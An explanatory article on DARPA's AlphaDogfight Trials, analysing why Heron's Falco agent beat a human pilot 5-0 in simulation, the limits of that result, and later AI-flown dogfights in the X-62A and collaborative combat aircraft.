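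PHANG-MAN, Lockheed's agent, also beat an Air Force pilot 5-0, in a match that Pope and colleagues describe separately. The pilot had graduated from the same instructor course as Banger. The agent attacked from the front and the side, and exploited any mistake that let it get behind him.

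## What the win showed about AI and human pilots

People drew three claims from the 5-0 score, each stronger than the last: that Falco won this game, that AI flies dogfights better than people, and that AI is ready for real air combat. Nobody disputes that Falco won. Some researchers support the claim about skill. DeMay and colleagues concluded that AI agents "could surpass the performance of human experts", and Pope and colleagues wrote much the same about Lockheed Martin's agent.

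When Overt Defense asked Heron's Darcey about misconceptions, he brought up critics who thought the agent had a great advantage and the win was oversold. "Absolutely it was," he answered, because Heron knew from the start that its agent would have perfect state information. He said the point was to show that the defence industry should take the technology seriously. He also said Heron didn't want to replace fighter pilots and was building tools to assist them and keep them safer.

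DARPA was mainly interested in what pilots would think of the fights. Javorsek told Aviation Week that he would count the event a success if it convinced "even a couple of pilots" that Falco was making intelligent, creative decisions. Falco seems to have convinced Banger, who said he would "have a lack of integrity" if he said afterwards that he didn't trust the AI's fine control and its ability to get kills. He would happily let an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shots he avoids himself. He and Grayson both still expected human pilots to have a job. Grayson pictured a pilot making the larger decisions while an algorithm flies the aircraft.

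### Exact numbers against a headset

APL tried to give Banger the same information as the agent. Current and former pilots helped APL decide what his headset should display and how.

Falco received exact numbers, while Banger had to read a display, make a decision and move his hands. Falco sent commands every tenth of a second, and people usually need about twice that long to react to even a simple signal. The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) quotes Banger as saying afterwards that the AI could adjust "on a nanosecond level", which was an exaggeration.

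No real fighter has perfect information about its opponent, and small errors matter a lot when the gun cone is only 17 feet across at its closest range. If a fighter's sensors placed the opponent 10 feet to one side of its true position, even a perfectly steady attack would miss at that range, where the gun did the most damage.

Human eyesight is imprecise too, so an agent with ordinary sensors might still out-aim a person. Researchers could test this by adding errors and delays to Falco's inputs and seeing how quickly its results got worse. Heron has not published such a test, so outsiders can't tell how much of the win came from better flying and how much from better information.

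More recent flights show that AI can work with real sensors, at least on an easier task. In April 2026, AI agents flew the X-62A, the modified F-16 used in DARPA's ACE programme, and intercepted airborne targets 27 times over eight flights using data from an infrared sensor (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Intercepting an aircraft means finding it and flying to meet it, which presumably takes much less precision than holding it within one degree of the nose.

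### Safety rules and habits

In training, US pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees, where 0 is a shot from directly behind and 180 is head-on. The contest had neither rule, and Javorsek said the agents were "capitalizing on precisely those limitations".

These limits would not apply in a war, but Banger said that training builds habits, which a pilot would take into combat. C.W. Lemoine, a former F-16 pilot who analysed the match in a video, noticed that Banger flew a standard plan and did not try a frontal shot even when he had the chance. If most pilots would do the same in a real fight, an agent without the habit has an advantage over them. Javorsek was pleased with this result because it let DARPA explore tactics that pilots reject as too risky.

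Some of the risk is real, though. The contest's gun worked at ranges down to 500 feet. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 feet per second cover that distance in 0.4 seconds, which gives Falco time for about four commands before a collision. The agent could fly that close because a near miss had no consequences for it.

The Aviationist argued that this matters less for an expendable drone. But it added that an enemy who recovered a downed drone might be able to copy its AI, so even an expendable drone may need to protect itself to some degree.

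### The pilot's body

A pilot in a 9 G turn has to strain to stay conscious. Banger didn't feel these forces in his chair, so he avoided a handicap he would have had in a real F-16. Falco got no matching benefit, because its simulated aircraft couldn't turn harder than a real one. An uncrewed fighter built to withstand higher forces could make harder turns.

Pilots use physical sensations when they fly. Lemoine said that real fighter pilots do not practise dogfighting in simulators, which lack the forces, noise and field of view of a cockpit. He thought an experienced flight-simulator player might do better in this setting than a real pilot. GTRI, the Georgia Tech team, also noted that pilots don't usually train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have been different in a real aircraft.

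It is hard to say whether the setup helped or hurt Banger overall. The lack of physical strain probably helped him most in the long turning fight at the end, while the unfamiliar cockpit probably hurt him most in the quick early fights.

### A gamer shoots Falco down

DARPA did not let the agents learn during the contest, so Banger faced the same policy in all five fights. He could change his tactics between fights, and he lasted longer each time, but he had only about 10 minutes of fighting in which to find a weakness.

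In January 2021 a flight-simulator player called Sungho, known as "Ace", also fought Falco, after winning a tournament that Lemoine had organised in the video game Digital Combat Simulator. Ace lost the first several fights but shot Falco down in one of the five, according to Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco*. It was the first time a human had beaten the agent.

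Heron congratulated Ace and said he had shown "human adaptability and real-time learning that AI does not have (yet)". The company was happy that Falco "did not totally fall apart" as he improved, and added that a best-of-seven match would have been interesting.

Overt Defense's article does not make clear which simulator Ace and Falco used. The tournament took place in DCS, but Falco had learned to fly in APL's JSBSim environment and depended on measurements from it, so Heron probably used that environment or a copy of it. If the match was in DCS, Falco was flying an aircraft that behaved differently from the one it had trained on, which would make its four other fights more impressive.

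Ace's win fits Lemoine's view that a gamer might do better than a pilot, but it was only one fight. Ace could also have studied recordings of Falco's earlier matches, which were public by then. The two results are also not clearly different. The table shows how often an agent would win all five fights, or lose exactly one, if it had the same chance of winning each fight.

| Chance of winning each fight | Wins all five | Loses exactly one |
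|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 16% |
| 70% | 17% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 41% |
| 90% | 59% | 33% |

An agent that wins 80% of its fights would quite often produce either result. Banger's 5-0 defeat is good evidence that Falco was better than him at this game, but it doesn't show that Falco was unbeatable. The table is also based on fixed odds, although a human who is learning should improve their odds over a longer match.

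An enemy that fights a fixed agent repeatedly can look for a trick that works every time. The agent's owner could retrain it between missions, but neither match tested how well or quickly Heron could have done that.

### Lockheed Martin's 5-0

PHANG-MAN also beat an Air Force pilot 5-0, using a different learning algorithm, control rate and rewards from Falco's. This makes Falco's win much less likely to have been due to a quirk of Heron's design.

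Pope and colleagues do not identify the pilot. They write that the top teams had the opportunity to fight "a graduate" of the Weapons Instructor Course, so it may have been Banger again. If so, the two matches tested two agents against the same human. Both agents also had the same perfect information, the same simplified gun and an opponent in the same virtual cockpit, so the second win doesn't show how much those conditions helped.

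### What the simulator left out

Each fight had two aircraft, one kind of weapon and no missiles, and every fight against Banger, the human pilot, began from a neutral position. The Aviationist wrote that a different starting position, a second opponent or more realistic rules would probably have changed the outcome. That's a guess, but the match against Banger didn't test any of these changes. The objection about starting positions is the weakest, because the agents had fought each other from good and bad positions on the second day of the final, and Falco ranked first after those rounds.

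DARPA never thought one-on-one fights were enough. Javorsek planned to move on to two aircraft against one, then two against two, and eventually whole campaigns. Grayson said machines were still "a long way off" from the strategic and intuitive decisions of managing a battle.

The simulator is another reason for doubt. Javorsek suspected that Falco might have exploited a quirk in the software, and The Next Web quoted him as saying that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". Lockheed's similar success doesn't rule this out, because both teams trained in the same environment and could have found the same quirk.

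Lockheed's team found a different sign of fragility. Its agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. Given the same inputs, the same network gave outputs that differed at about the sixth decimal place, probably because the processors rounded numbers differently. At 50 commands a second, these differences added up and put the aircraft on a different path. The team responded by cutting off the extra decimals.

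A real F-16 will differ from its simulation by far more than one part in a million, so a single simulated fight is a poor guide to how the same fight would go in the air. Pressman quoted Javorsek saying that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone". The agent would not necessarily lose most of its fights in a real aircraft, though, since a small change can turn a loss into a win as easily as a win into a loss.

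### What Falco lacked as a wingman

DARPA wanted AI that could fight alongside a pilot, which Falco could not do. Darcey told Overt Defense that Falco could not accept input "from a human or from anyone really", so a pilot could not tell it to hold back, protect another aircraft or attack a different target.

Falco's tactics would also cause trouble in a team. If it predicted that its human wingman would make head-on passes, Darcey said, it would respond badly when the wingman didn't. Heron had trained it only for duels, where it never had to predict a partner's actions. Darcey suggested imitation learning, in which an agent learns from examples of human behaviour, as one possible remedy.

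The human has to understand the agent as well. Darcey mentioned people who had played the video game Dota 2 alongside OpenAI's agent and said working out what it needed them to do felt like solving a puzzle. He did not want pilots to have that problem in combat. Banger, by contrast, described an ideal wingman as one that could predict his actions 98 or 99% of the time.

Pope and colleagues thought their own agent might make a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters and head-on attacks aren't practical, because it gave more weight to its position. They did not test it in a team.

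### From the simulator to real aircraft

Heron planned to start by putting the AI into a cheap drone with a wingspan of two or three feet, "because we are going to crash them", Darcey said. At first the drone would receive its opponent's exact position, as Falco had in the simulator. Heron would then make the information more realistic and see where the agent failed. There seems to be no public report on how this went.

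When Shield AI bought Heron in July 2021, Darcey said the larger company would help Heron put its AI pilot on "a next-generation fighter", as Selinger reported.

DARPA meanwhile began to measure trust directly. Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers fitted with sensors that recorded their physical responses while an AI agent handled the dogfight and the pilot focused on managing the wider battle (DARPA, 2023). These responses gave researchers clues about whether the pilot trusted the agent, and they are better evidence of trust than one pilot's comments after losing a match.

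The first dogfight between an AI-controlled jet and a human pilot took place in September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights.

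The aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet in the nose-to-nose attacks, which otherwise sound similar to Falco's main tactic. Under the contest's damage formula, an attacker who breaks off at 2,000 feet deals 16% of the damage it would deal by continuing to 500 feet at the same speed. An agent that had to keep this distance would lose most of the benefit of Falco's opening attack.

Kohler did not report who won. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in the air. This supports the claim about skill more strongly than anything in the AlphaDogfight Trials, although Copp gave no scores or rules. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". The X-62A team fed data from each flight back into the simulator for more training.

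Progress was faster than Javorsek had expected, at least in experiments. The Aviationist reported in 2020 that he thought even fully developed versions of the contest's systems would need 10 years before they could fly a real F-16. AI agents were dogfighting in the X-62A about three years later. By September 2026 they were doing so "routinely", according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and DARPA's next goal was combat beyond visual range, where the pilots can't see each other.

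In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying an ordinary F-16 from the Air Force's fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot hand over control with a switch. The pilot stays on board to monitor the agent. The programme's manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in modern warfare. AI agents can now fly dogfights under supervision, but their developers don't say they are ready for war.

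Falco's contest has little bearing on the dispute over whether an AI should decide when to fire, because Falco's gun fired automatically and every target was an enemy. Copp reported that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A during a dogfight and said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. Kendall added that humans would always oversee the use of weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned against leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software.

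Shield AI now works on the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. Singsit (2026), in *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider*, reported its selection in February 2026. On 26 October its Hivemind software flew several of these jets in formation, according to Comoglio (2026) in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. The jets also practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

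No public source appears to show that Falco's network, reward or league of opponents carried over to these jets. Kohler lists Shield AI, Lockheed Martin and EpiSci, another AlphaDogfight entrant, among the five industry partners on the X-62A, but does not say whose agent flew which fight. Heron's staff may well have brought their experience to Hivemind, but formation flying and long-range tactics are very different from a gun duel, and Shield AI would have had to add the teamwork that Falco lacked.
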